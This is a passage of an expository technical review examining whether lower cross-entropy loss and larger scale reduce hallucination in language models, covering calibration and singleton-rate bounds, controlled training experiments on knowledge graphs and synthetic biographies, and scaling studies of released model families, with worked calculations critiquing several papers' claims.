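The floor binds only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it so. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Multiply the probabilities of all texts in A by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is again 1. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) q(A))

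At s = 1 the slope of this curve is q(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. So if the model family is flexible enough to make this adjustment, a model at a minimum of the loss must have δ = 0.

For the model in the birthday example that abstains 90% of the time, A contains only "I don't know". The slope is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the loss falls if the model abstains less. The loss is lowest at s = 1/9, where the model abstains half the time, the same rate as in the text.

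Cross-entropy can push only weakly towards calibration. Correcting a miscalibration of δ lowers the loss by at least 2δ² nats per text, and sometimes by little more. With δ = 0.1, the reduction can be as small as 0.02 nats, or 0.0001 nats per token on a 200-token text, which is too small to notice on a scaling curve. A low average loss therefore does not by itself show that δ is small, and the argument for calibration depends on training reaching a minimum.

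The direct evidence on calibration is also weaker than it looks. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) reprint the GPT-4 charts and note that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the generative calibration in their theorem. The growing randomness that Cao studied in generated text is a different measure from δ, but it is a reason not to assume that long outputs are calibrated.

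Researchers could check δ by comparing how often training texts and generated texts exceed the threshold. This requires a value for |E|, which is 364 for a birthday but unknown for an essay. A large δ would remove the guarantee that a model hallucinates, but it would not in itself be a good sign, because a model that guesses too often is also miscalibrated.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala first showed how much a calibrated model must hallucinate when facts follow no pattern. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Predicting such sentences is useful in a phone keyboard, but almost all of the ones a model invents will be false. They defined calibration over pieces of information instead of tokens because trigram models are calibrated token by token but write mostly gibberish.

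Their bound uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training documents n, with at most one fact per document. In its simplest form, it holds with a probability of at least 99% over the training text:

hallucination rate ≥ share appearing once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

It assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It also leaves out prompts and abstention, which the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues adds. In the newer version each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. The training text gives that answer with some probability and otherwise abstains. The singleton rate is the number of prompts that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With 99% probability,

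hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning that none of the other 999 statements is about the same person. The singleton rate, 20%, therefore estimates the chance that a new statement will be about someone the corpus has never covered. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Singletons matter to the theorem because of this estimate. The model may well memorise all 200 of those birthdays, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will get them wrong.

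When a calibrated model is asked about people it has never seen, it gives a birthday about as often as the training text does, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. This leads to the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The hallucination rate here is the share of all replies, including abstentions, that are false when prompts are drawn as often as they occur in the training text, so well-known people count more.

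The corrections matter for small collections. With a million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed floor is only 7.7%. With 100 million it is 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the floor is nearly the best possible, by describing an efficient algorithm whose model is perfectly calibrated (in the sense of δ) and whose error rate is at most

singleton rate − singleton rate/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

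where |E| is here the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For the 100 million birthday examples this is 20.1%. Calibration alone does not force a model to hallucinate more than that.

This lower bound therefore does not apply to facts that recur in the text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that references to books and articles are mostly facts of this kind, because authors, libraries and indexes all list them. Models still invent references, so the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity. By contrast, if half of all posts about who ate what for lunch occur only once, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it writes.

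### What the floor means for larger models

The singleton bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Adding parameters can help a model recall what its training text contains, and so lower its hallucination rate towards that bound, but it cannot supply a birthday that the text never gave.

The same limit appears in the loss. Suppose 20% of the replies in the birthday text are dates for people the model has never seen. At best, the model can spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, so its loss on each of these replies is log 365, or 5.9 nats, higher than if it knew the date. Averaged over all replies, the excess is at least 1.18 nats per reply, whatever the model's size. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, this excess is part of the term for limited data, which stays the same as the model grows. An excess of 1.18 nats puts the ceiling on the rate of false statements at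 69%, far above the singleton rate of 20%, so the loss only loosely limits that rate even when every assumption holds.

More data does not always lower the floor. If the corpus of 1,000 statements gains 1,000 more about people it already mentions at least twice, the singleton rate falls from 20% to 10%. If the new statements instead have the same mix of famous and obscure people as the original corpus, and the obscure people are all new, 400 of the 2,000 statements are singletons and the rate stays at 20%. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, as in the second case, the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

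Even the fall to 10% may not help a user who asks only about obscure people. The theorem averages over questions with the same mix as the training text, so part of the improvement comes from asking about famous people more often.

The floor applies to calibrated base models, so it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated. OpenAI also says in its summary of the paper that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain. Post-training can therefore take a model below the floor, so the singleton rate does not predict how often a finished chatbot will hallucinate.

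The theorem assumes that answers follow no pattern and that each has a single wording, though in real text a person's school year or career may narrow down a date of birth. It also counts a long biography as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten. Kalai and colleagues argue that false training text, several wordings for each fact and unfamiliar prompts would tend to raise the error rate, so the floor is conservative. That is plausible for arbitrary facts, but partial patterns can lower the error rate. If other information in the training text determines an answer that the text never states, a model that finds the pattern can answer correctly.

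### Learning from true examples alone

The singleton theorem concerns models that fit their text well. Wu and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee a low hallucination rate from true examples alone when it must choose from a fixed set of models. Their proof uses only two models, one that writes random numbers between 0 and 0.5 and one that writes random numbers between 0.5 and 1.

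In one possible world, every number in the lower half of a range counts as a fact, but in the upper half only the numbers on a long, finite list do. In another, the halves swap roles. In both worlds, the training examples are all facts and come equally from the two halves. Because the list is long, a training sample will probably contain no repeated number, and without repetitions, samples from the two worlds look alike. One model never hallucinates in the first world but almost always does in the second, and another model does the reverse. Any rule for choosing between these models will pick the wrong one more than a third of the time in at least one of the worlds.

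This does not contradict the ceiling derived from the excess loss, because each model gives zero probability to half of the training text and so has infinite cross-entropy. The theorem shows what can go wrong when no available model comes close to the text. Language models normally give every string some probability and can approximate text far better than this pair can, so the result limits what can be guaranteed but does not estimate how often training fails.

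A learner free to output any distribution can avoid hallucination by repeating its training examples, but then it writes nothing new. Wu and colleagues show that it can do better if it knows in advance that the true set of facts belongs to a limited family. They measure the family's size by its VC dimension, the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. If this number is finite, a learner with enough true examples can keep hallucination below any chosen level while producing as much new text as the source does. Their procedure keeps every set of facts consistent with the examples, then picks the most informative distribution that would be nearly free of errors under all of them. It is not computationally efficient.

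The VC dimension for the birthdays of m unrelated people is m, because one proposed date for each person can be true or false independently of the rest. The number of examples needed for the guarantee therefore grows with the number of people, which is consistent with the singleton theorem. Rules such as those of arithmetic can have a small VC dimension no matter how many statements they cover. Wu and colleagues see post-training with human feedback as one practical way to supply factual knowledge that the examples lack.

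Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, construct a case in which minimising cross-entropy on true examples selects a model that makes errors, even though a perfect model is available. Each question has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the two correct answers are equally likely to appear in the text. The perfect model assigns each correct answer a probability of ½. Each of the other models assigns 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. These models differ in which correct answer they favour on each question.

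If every training question is different, some rival model happens to favour the observed answer every time. Its training loss is 0.47 nats per question, against 0.69 for the perfect model, so minimising the loss selects the rival despite its 25% error rate. As in the sentence about Paris, the loss does not depend on how the probability left over from the observed answer is distributed.

On new questions, however, the rival model's top answer matches the observed answer only half the time, and its average loss is 1.27 nats, compared with 0.69 for the other model. A held-out sample would show this higher loss. The example is therefore strong evidence against trusting training loss when a model has memorised its examples, as may happen in post-training on a small set of demonstrations. It is much weaker evidence against scaling laws, because they describe loss on text the model has not memorised.

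### Validity against breadth

It is easy to build a model that never writes a falsehood if it may leave out most of what is true. *Language Generation in the Limit* by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) formalise this trade-off between validity and breadth. According to Kalai and colleagues, the two papers show that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones (mode collapse). As with the result of Wu and colleagues, how widely the theorems apply depends on the classes of languages they cover. A model with useful prior knowledge of which texts are valid may face a milder trade-off.

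A narrow model may still be useful. For example, users may be glad of a medical assistant that covers only the thousand drugs it can describe accurately. Abstention narrows a model's range openly, because the user learns that the model has no answer.

Cross-entropy strongly favours models that cover all the valid texts, even if they also write falsehoods. A model that matches a true text distribution, except that it puts 10% of its probability on falsehoods, has an excess loss of 0.11 nats per text. Suppose a second model writes no falsehoods, but it gives a set of rare valid texts, which together have 1% of the true probability, only a billionth of their proper probability and spreads the remainder over the other valid texts. Its excess loss is about 0.20 nats, so choosing by cross-entropy would select the first model.

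## Training experiments that track loss and hallucination together

When a model is trained on ordinary web text, nobody knows exactly which facts the text contains. A false answer may mean that the fact was missing from the text, that the model failed to retain it, or that the model learned a falsehood from the text. Several teams have removed this ambiguity by building the training data themselves, so they can check every output against a complete list of facts.

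### Models trained on a knowledge graph

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* compares loss and hallucination most directly. Jiri Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models from scratch on a database of facts, each a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as an album, the relation "has track" and the name of a song. The models trained only on these triplets, using the usual cross-entropy loss. To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a predicate and had it generate the object. An output counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair. The models had no way to abstain, so the hallucination rate is the share of all completions that were wrong.

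The five model sizes ranged from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters. The full dataset had about 556 million triplets, and the team also used samples of about 65 million and 6.5 million. Models made up to 200 passes (epochs) over the smallest sample, up to 20 over the middle one and at most two over the full set.

Larger and longer-trained models generally hallucinated less on a fixed dataset. More data raised the hallucination rate when model size and number of epochs were fixed, because every added triplet was another fact to memorise. Models needed 20 or more epochs to approach the lowest rate possible for their size, whereas developers of large language models have usually trained for one epoch or a few. The largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of the facts in the smallest sample wrong, although it had seen each one many times.

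Hoffmann and colleagues had used their scaling law to work out how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens to get the lowest loss. Hron and colleagues found that a hallucination rate of 5% or less took a model about ten times larger than that rule recommends for the same number of tokens, and therefore about ten times the compute. A model sized to minimize loss for its compute budget was therefore too small to recall facts that reliably.

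On facts kept out of training, no model got its hallucination rate below 50%. This is expected from the singleton theorem, because song titles and dates of birth can rarely be worked out from other facts. Beyond a certain point, longer training improved the models' recall of facts they had seen but made them worse on unseen facts. A single hallucination rate covering both could therefore rise or fall with longer training, depending on the proportion of seen and unseen facts in the test.

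### Where the loss followed hallucination and where it did not

In most of these comparisons, the hallucination rate rose and fell with the training loss. Larger models had a lower loss and a lower hallucination rate on the same data. Both figures rose when the dataset grew, although the scaling law had forecast that more data would lower the loss.

The match is less close than it appears, however, because the loss covered every token, including the subject. A model that had memorised all 6.5 million triplets perfectly still could not predict which one would come next. If all are equally likely, that uncertainty adds 15.7 nats to the loss per triplet, or about 1.2 nats for each of its 13 or so tokens. For 65 million triplets it adds 18.0 nats, or about 1.4 per token. The loss would therefore have risen by nearly 0.2 nats per token even if neither model had ever hallucinated.

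In two of the models, with 113 million and 404 million parameters, hallucination rates on the smallest sample turned upward as training compute increased, even though training loss did not rise. Hron and colleagues conclude that a breakdown in training did not cause the upturns, but do not identify the cause.

Temperature controls how a model picks tokens from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it draws each token according to those probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the best model's hallucination rate on seen facts from about 5% to about 1.5%, while the loss stayed the same because the parameters did not change. The lower temperature also reduced coverage. For an album with a dozen tracks, a model at temperature 0 names fewer of them across repeated attempts.

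These results may not fully carry over to web text. In the knowledge graph, each fact appears once per epoch, in one wording, with no false versions and few clues to it elsewhere, whereas web text repeats well-known facts thousands of times. Hron and colleagues suggest that this repetition is why more data lowers the loss of ordinary models, and it may also lower hallucination on those facts. The finding that more data makes things worse is therefore best read as applying to facts that do not recur. The models were also small even by 2024 standards, and the team could not rule out that much larger ones would do better on unseen facts.

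### Detecting the errors that remain

In the same study, the researchers tested whether a second model could catch the hallucinations that scale had not removed. They trained detectors on each model's outputs. The most effective detector was a full copy of the model, retrained to judge a complete triplet. They evaluated the detectors with the precision–recall curve instead of accuracy, because a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate if only 5% of outputs are false. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags.

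By this measure, detectors did worse on the hallucinations of larger models. Hron and colleagues read this as evidence that the remaining errors are harder to detect. But the area under the curve also depends on how common hallucinations are, although they treat it as independent. Take a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of true outputs. If half of all outputs are false, 94% of its flags are correct. If 5% are false, only 46% are, even though the detector is just as good at telling false outputs from true ones. Some of the reported decline must come from this effect, and the published curves do not show how much. Either way, as hallucinations become rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false.

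### Loss on the fact-bearing tokens

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to measure loss only on the tokens that stated facts. These tokens gave the values of six attributes for each person, including a date of birth, a university and an employer, and no attribute gave any clue to the others. The team measured the loss in sentences whose wording the model had not seen for that person, so the model could not do well by memorising a sentence.

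Their standard model had 44 million parameters, and its loss went through three phases. It first fell quickly as the model learned how common each value was, such as which universities occurred most often. It then stayed level at exactly the loss of an ideal predictor that knows those frequencies but nothing about individuals. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. Finally, the loss fell again as the model learned who had which attributes. Here the loss does measure factual knowledge, because it can fall below the plateau only if the model knows something about particular people.

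Yet hallucination appeared in that same third phase, when the model began to recall the people it had read about and also became overconfident about people it had never read about. A model that knows nothing about a person should spread its probability for their birthday evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of 5.9 nats. If it puts 90% on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is about 8.2 nats. Measuring loss on unfamiliar people would therefore reveal the overconfidence, even while loss on familiar people keeps falling.

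Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean this overconfidence, not a count of false statements. Both models just described would give the wrong birthday 364 times in 365 if they had to answer. Their difference in confidence matters when a system can abstain, because abstaining at the right times requires the model to be less confident about people it does not know.

### Popular facts that displace rare ones

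In the knowledge graph, each triplet appeared once per epoch. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some statements are much more common than similar ones. When they asked a Qwen chat model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. They attribute this to "machine learning" overshadowing "African", so that the model answered as if "African" were missing from the question.

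To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on two kinds of made-up statements that share most of their tokens but differ in a short cue and in the answer that follows. One kind, the popular statements, outnumbers the other, the rare ones. The researchers then measured how often the model gave the popular answer to a prompt with the rare cue, and divided this by how often it gave the popular answer correctly. The result is the relative hallucination rate, R. If the two figures are 45% and 90%, R is 50%.

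R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

- relative popularity P, the number of popular statements for each rare one: R = α log(P/P₀)
- relative length L, the length of the shared tokens and the cue together, divided by the length of the cue: R = β log(L/L₀)
- model size S, the number of parameters: R = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the quantities marked 0 are fitted constants. In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", the cue "singer" is one word of seven, so L is 7. Each doubling of P, L or S adds a fixed amount to the rate. The lines cannot continue forever, since a model can give the wrong answer to at most 100% of the rare prompts. The team varied one quantity at a time, so the results are three separate curves, not one formula for all three quantities.

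Zhang and colleagues then used the curves from the synthetic runs to predict the hallucination rates of models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on English sentences. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the actual rate is 50%. This is unusually accurate for a forecast of hallucination. But the fine-tuning sentences were also artificial, and the team set their popularity and length. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet measure P precisely for real text.

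The law includes no term for loss. The team trained its models from scratch until the cross-entropy converged, and overshadowing remained. It can remain at low loss because rare answers make up so little of the text. If there are 100 popular statements for each rare one, and each statement has six tokens, a rare answer is one token in 606. Giving every rare answer a probability of only 0.2 then adds less than 0.003 nats to the model's average loss.

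R rose with model size, while larger models hallucinated less in the knowledge-graph experiment. Both results can be true because R covers a single kind of error, on prompts built to provoke it, whereas the DeepMind team counted every wrong completion. A larger model could get more facts right overall and still be more prone to this one mistake. The synthetic setting may also exaggerate the mistake, because in real text a word such as "African" occurs in many other contexts from which a model can learn what it means.

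Zhang and colleagues also reduced the effect without training. Their method hides parts of the prompt to find the overshadowed cue, then favours answers that become more probable when the cue is visible. On one set of questions about when events happened, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41.4% to 65.0%. As with temperature, hallucination changed while the model's loss stayed the same.

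### Varying the share of facts that appear once

The singleton theorem gives a floor for hallucination, and Miao and Kearns (2025) measured actual rates in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated, which moved the share of singletons from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A rate below the singleton share is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration also increased and the theorem subtracts it from the singleton share.

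They then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. At lower singleton rates, the models again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

Next they deliberately miscalibrated the models. In one run with T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the steps and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the intervention.

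Miao and Kearns tracked a measure related to the excess loss throughout. They sorted statements into bins by the probability the model gives them, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bins' shares of the training data and of the model's output. In the bigram experiments, datasets with more singletons produced both a higher divergence and more hallucination. In T5-Small, where the researchers skewed the training through repetition, the divergence rose but hallucination fell. Because the measure is coarse, its rise in T5-Small does not prove that the token-level loss also rose.

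Repetition probably reduces hallucination by narrowing what the model writes about. A model that has seen some biographies far more often than the rest will write those more often when generating freely, and it tends to get them right. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias. The result also depends on the type of model. With GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

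Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, applied the idea to much larger models, gpt-oss-20b and the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In their main task, the model reads a description of a material and proposes its chemical formula. A singleton here is a combination of elements, rather than a fact, that occurs only once in the training set. The team fine-tuned the models on sets of 10,000 examples with singleton rates from 0% to 100%.

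As the rate rose, the models correctly proposed more materials that were absent from their training data. Hallucinations by gpt-oss-20b also rose on held-out materials from the same database snapshot as the training set. These discoveries and hallucinations both come from the probability that a model puts on things it has never seen. If a fraction g of the probability on plausible unseen candidates falls on true ones, the model makes g/(1 − g) discoveries for each hallucination. At g = 0.2, that is one discovery for every four hallucinations.

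This changes how to read the singleton theorem, because Kalai and Vempala assumed that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for a correct guess. Chemistry has patterns, so a model can sometimes be right about things that are not in its training data, and removing rare items from that data would lose some of those correct answers. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct, since the test accepts only the recorded formula and another material might fit the description.

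Uzunoglu and colleagues tracked calibration error instead of loss. When they ran the second stage of fine-tuning for three or five epochs rather than one, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and adding singletons no longer led to more discoveries. Their models are far larger than those Miao and Kearns fine-tuned, but they had already been pretrained on web text, and in the materials task the controlled data came to only 14,000 examples across both stages. The experiment therefore shows the effect of fine-tuning on a pretrained model and does not track hallucination during pretraining.

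### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Invented facts make checking easy, but a model may treat them differently from real ones, so Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used questions about real facts from Wikidata, a public database. To find out what their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew, they first put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

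They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 epochs it had learned them all and had become worse at answering other questions.

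A linear formula described the damage well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

For a dataset of half known and half unknown facts, the predicted score is about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. In the most extreme run, which used only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the original model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

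By the end of the run, the model answered every training question correctly, so performance on the development set was a better guide to hallucination than performance on the training data. Like the case Dhanakshirur and colleagues constructed, this is evidence against trusting loss on memorised examples, not directly against scaling laws. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers as their proxy for hallucination, which suits a test where the model is expected to answer every question but not one that allows abstention.

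Later work has looked for the cause. Zucchet and colleagues found that training a model on information about new people quickly corrupts what it has stored about people it learned about earlier. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports other researchers' observation that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a formula for forgetting.

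### Random answers and the capacity to memorise

Li, Consul and colleagues (2024), in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about learning new facts. All worked for Lamini, a vendor, and the paper promotes the company's training method and model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on a set of questions whose answers they had replaced with random 32-character strings. After about 100 epochs, the training loss was close to zero, as it was with the real answers. The model's replies to unrelated questions were mostly unchanged, and so was its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

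This seems to conflict with the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured, but differences between the setups could explain it. The Lamini team froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones, and a random string is unlikely to compete with a real answer to another question. The test questions in the PaLM experiment were also much closer to the training questions. Lamini's evidence for unchanged answers consists largely of a few sample replies and the exam score, which only weakly support a claim that new facts do no harm.

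When loss on the targeted facts is near zero, the model reproduces the trained answer almost every time, as the mathematics predicts. But it will reproduce whatever the training text contained. When asked what year a man climbed a tower of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model trained on random answers gave a string of meaningless letters and digits in place of the year. The training also didn't help with questions outside the training set. In answer to one of these, the same model claimed that men have 2.3 to 3.4 more ribs than women.

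Li and colleagues argue that standard measures of generalisation cannot reveal hallucination, because a model that recalled none of the targeted facts and one that recalled all of them had about the same MMLU score. MMLU did not test those facts, so the comparison shows only that a broad test can miss a narrow set of facts. They also claim in the abstract to show theoretically that models hallucinate when their training loss is above a threshold, but the paper contains no derivation of this result.

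The paper claims that a model can memorise at least as many facts as it has parameters. A more cautious version says that two billion added parameters can store at least one billion facts, or one fact for every two parameters. Whether this is possible depends on how much information a fact contains. Two parameters stored at the usual 16 bits each hold 32 bits. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, but each of the paper's own test strings, made of 32 random capital letters and digits, takes about 165, so the claim cannot be true of those strings.

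The knowledge-graph models were far from that density. The largest had about 250 parameters for each triplet in the smallest sample and still got about one in twenty wrong. That ratio describes one training recipe and is not a limit on what a network can store. The number of parameters seems not to have been the only obstacle, since the same model hallucinated much more after one or two epochs than after 20 or more.

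## How hallucination varies with scale in released models

Developers train released models on ordinary web text and usually change several things at once from one model to the next. A larger model may also be newer, have seen more data and have had post-training that makes it abstain more often. Comparisons within one model family therefore isolate the effect of size best, because the models share a design and, usually, their training text. The effect of size is hardest to measure in the frontier models that most people use, because their developers rarely publish how large they are.

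On TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the larger models of the time generally gave fewer truthful answers than the smaller ones. People often write these misconceptions, so a model that predicts web text better can be expected to repeat them more often. The result is limited to a narrow kind of question and to models that are now outdated.

### Falling loss with accuracy at the level of guessing

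In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) measured loss and accuracy in two families of openly released models, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). Each model answered 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, the loss on these questions fell by 31%, while accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4%. But on simple arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% as the loss fell. Marín calculates that the loss improved about 48 times faster than accuracy, and concludes that larger models learn to give wrong answers confidently on knowledge tasks.

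That ratio does not follow from the paper's figures. The loss fell by 31.1% and accuracy rose by a relative 2.1%, a ratio of about 15. A single extra right answer, 49 out of 250 instead of 48, would produce the same 2.1% rise. One more right answer would have halved the ratio, and one fewer would have made it infinite.

A simpler explanation is that none of these models could do the problems. Guessing among four options gets 25% right on average, and on 250 questions about 95% of guessers would score between 19.6% and 30.4%. The OPT scores lie at the bottom edge of that range. All the models answered the same questions, so their agreement adds little support for the systematic bias towards wrong answers that Marín infers from scores below 25%. If a model picks the same letter every time, its score is the share of questions for which that letter is right. Several models that did this would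 all get nearly the same score, and the OPT scores differ by only three questions.

The loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats, which fits this explanation. If this loss measures the probability of the correct letter, a model that gave A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each would have a loss of 1.39 nats. Even the largest model's loss was higher than that, so the whole decline could come from learning that the answer should be one of four letters. Growing confidence in wrong answers would have raised the loss. A model that puts 97% on one wrong letter and 1% on each of the other three has a loss of 4.6 nats on that question.

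Scores on such small tests are unstable. In a second experiment in the same paper, the OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters score 50% and 44% on MMLU before any intervention, more than double their scores in the main experiment. All the MMLU scores in the second experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that it used only 16 questions.

Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and leaves open whether the pattern holds for other designs. The results support the measurement claim, because a large fall in loss came with no gain in accuracy. They provide little evidence about a ceiling on knowledge, because college algebra calls for calculation more than recall, and because distinguishing a ceiling from a slow start requires following a family of models until some score above chance.

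### Which part of the loss falls with size

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss into three parts and asked which of them improves with size. They begin with the rank of the correct token, meaning the token that actually came next in the text. If the model gives four other tokens a higher probability, the rank-based error e is 4, and if the correct token comes first, e is 0. Let p_e be the share of tokens with error e. For each e, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens in that group. Let C be the sum of these means, and let q_e be each mean divided by C. The loss is then exactly

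L = −Σ p_e log p_e + Σ p_e log(p_e/q_e) − log C

The first term, error-entropy, is the uncertainty about where the correct token will fall in the model's ranking. The second, self-alignment, is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and its pattern of errors. The third subtracts what Yan and colleagues call confidence, which grows when the model gives correct tokens higher probabilities overall.

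Suppose the correct token ranks first half the time, with a typical probability of 0.6, and second the other half, with a typical probability of 0.2. Then C is 0.8, and q is 0.75 for first place and 0.25 for second. Error-entropy is 0.69 nats, self-alignment is 0.14, and the last term adds 0.22, for a total loss of 1.06 nats.

The team computed the three parts for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. They checked how closely each part followed a power law in the number of parameters. The table gives R² for all the models together, where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means size explains none of the variation.

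| Text | Cross-entropy | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that only the error-entropy part of the loss follows a scaling law. This part makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, and they argue this is why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a pure power law predicts.

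The pooled figures support this better than the figures for separate families do. Self-alignment closely follows a power law in the Qwen family on Wikipedia, as does confidence in the GPT-2 family on C4 (R² of 0.94 for both). On C4, total cross-entropy fits a power law slightly better than error-entropy does in both the Pythia and GPT-2 families. The slowdown at large sizes also has an older explanation, the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which the power laws fitted here lack.

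The split helps show what scale improves, but it does not measure truth. The "correct" token is whatever a person wrote, so if the text repeats a myth, a model that ranks the myth first has an error of 0. Error-entropy is also not quite an error rate, because it would be zero for a model that always ranked the correct token second, even though that model would never write the correct token at temperature 0.

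The weak results for the other two parts may matter more for hallucination. A model can abstain at the right moments only if its probabilities reflect how likely it is to be wrong. If larger models improve mainly in how they rank tokens, they could get more facts right without getting better at estimating when they are wrong. This is a conjecture, because self-alignment groups predictions by the rank of the correct token, which is known only once the text is revealed, so it is not calibration in the usual sense.

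### An exponential curve for unsupported statements

A third study of model families measured hallucination itself, in the sense of statements that the given source does not support. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, took 19 models from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families, none larger than 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets to turn tables and other structured data into sentences. Four automatic metrics then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the sentences agreed with the data. Inconsistency is 1 minus that score, and the team fitted two curves to it, where N is the number of parameters:

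- a power law, A × N^α + B
- an exponential, C × e^(βN) + D

"Exponentially" in the title describes the shape of the curve and does not mean rapid growth. If inconsistency falls with model size, an exponential curve and a power law have different consequences. Suppose inconsistency is 0.2 above its floor in a model with one billion parameters and 0.1 above it in a model with three billion. On the exponential curve, every further two billion parameters halve the gap, so it is 0.003 at 13 billion. On the power law, the gap halves only when the model triples in size, so it is still 0.04 at 13 billion. An exponential decline would therefore be almost complete at 13 billion parameters, and the further fall in loss in much larger models would bring almost no reduction in hallucinations of this kind.

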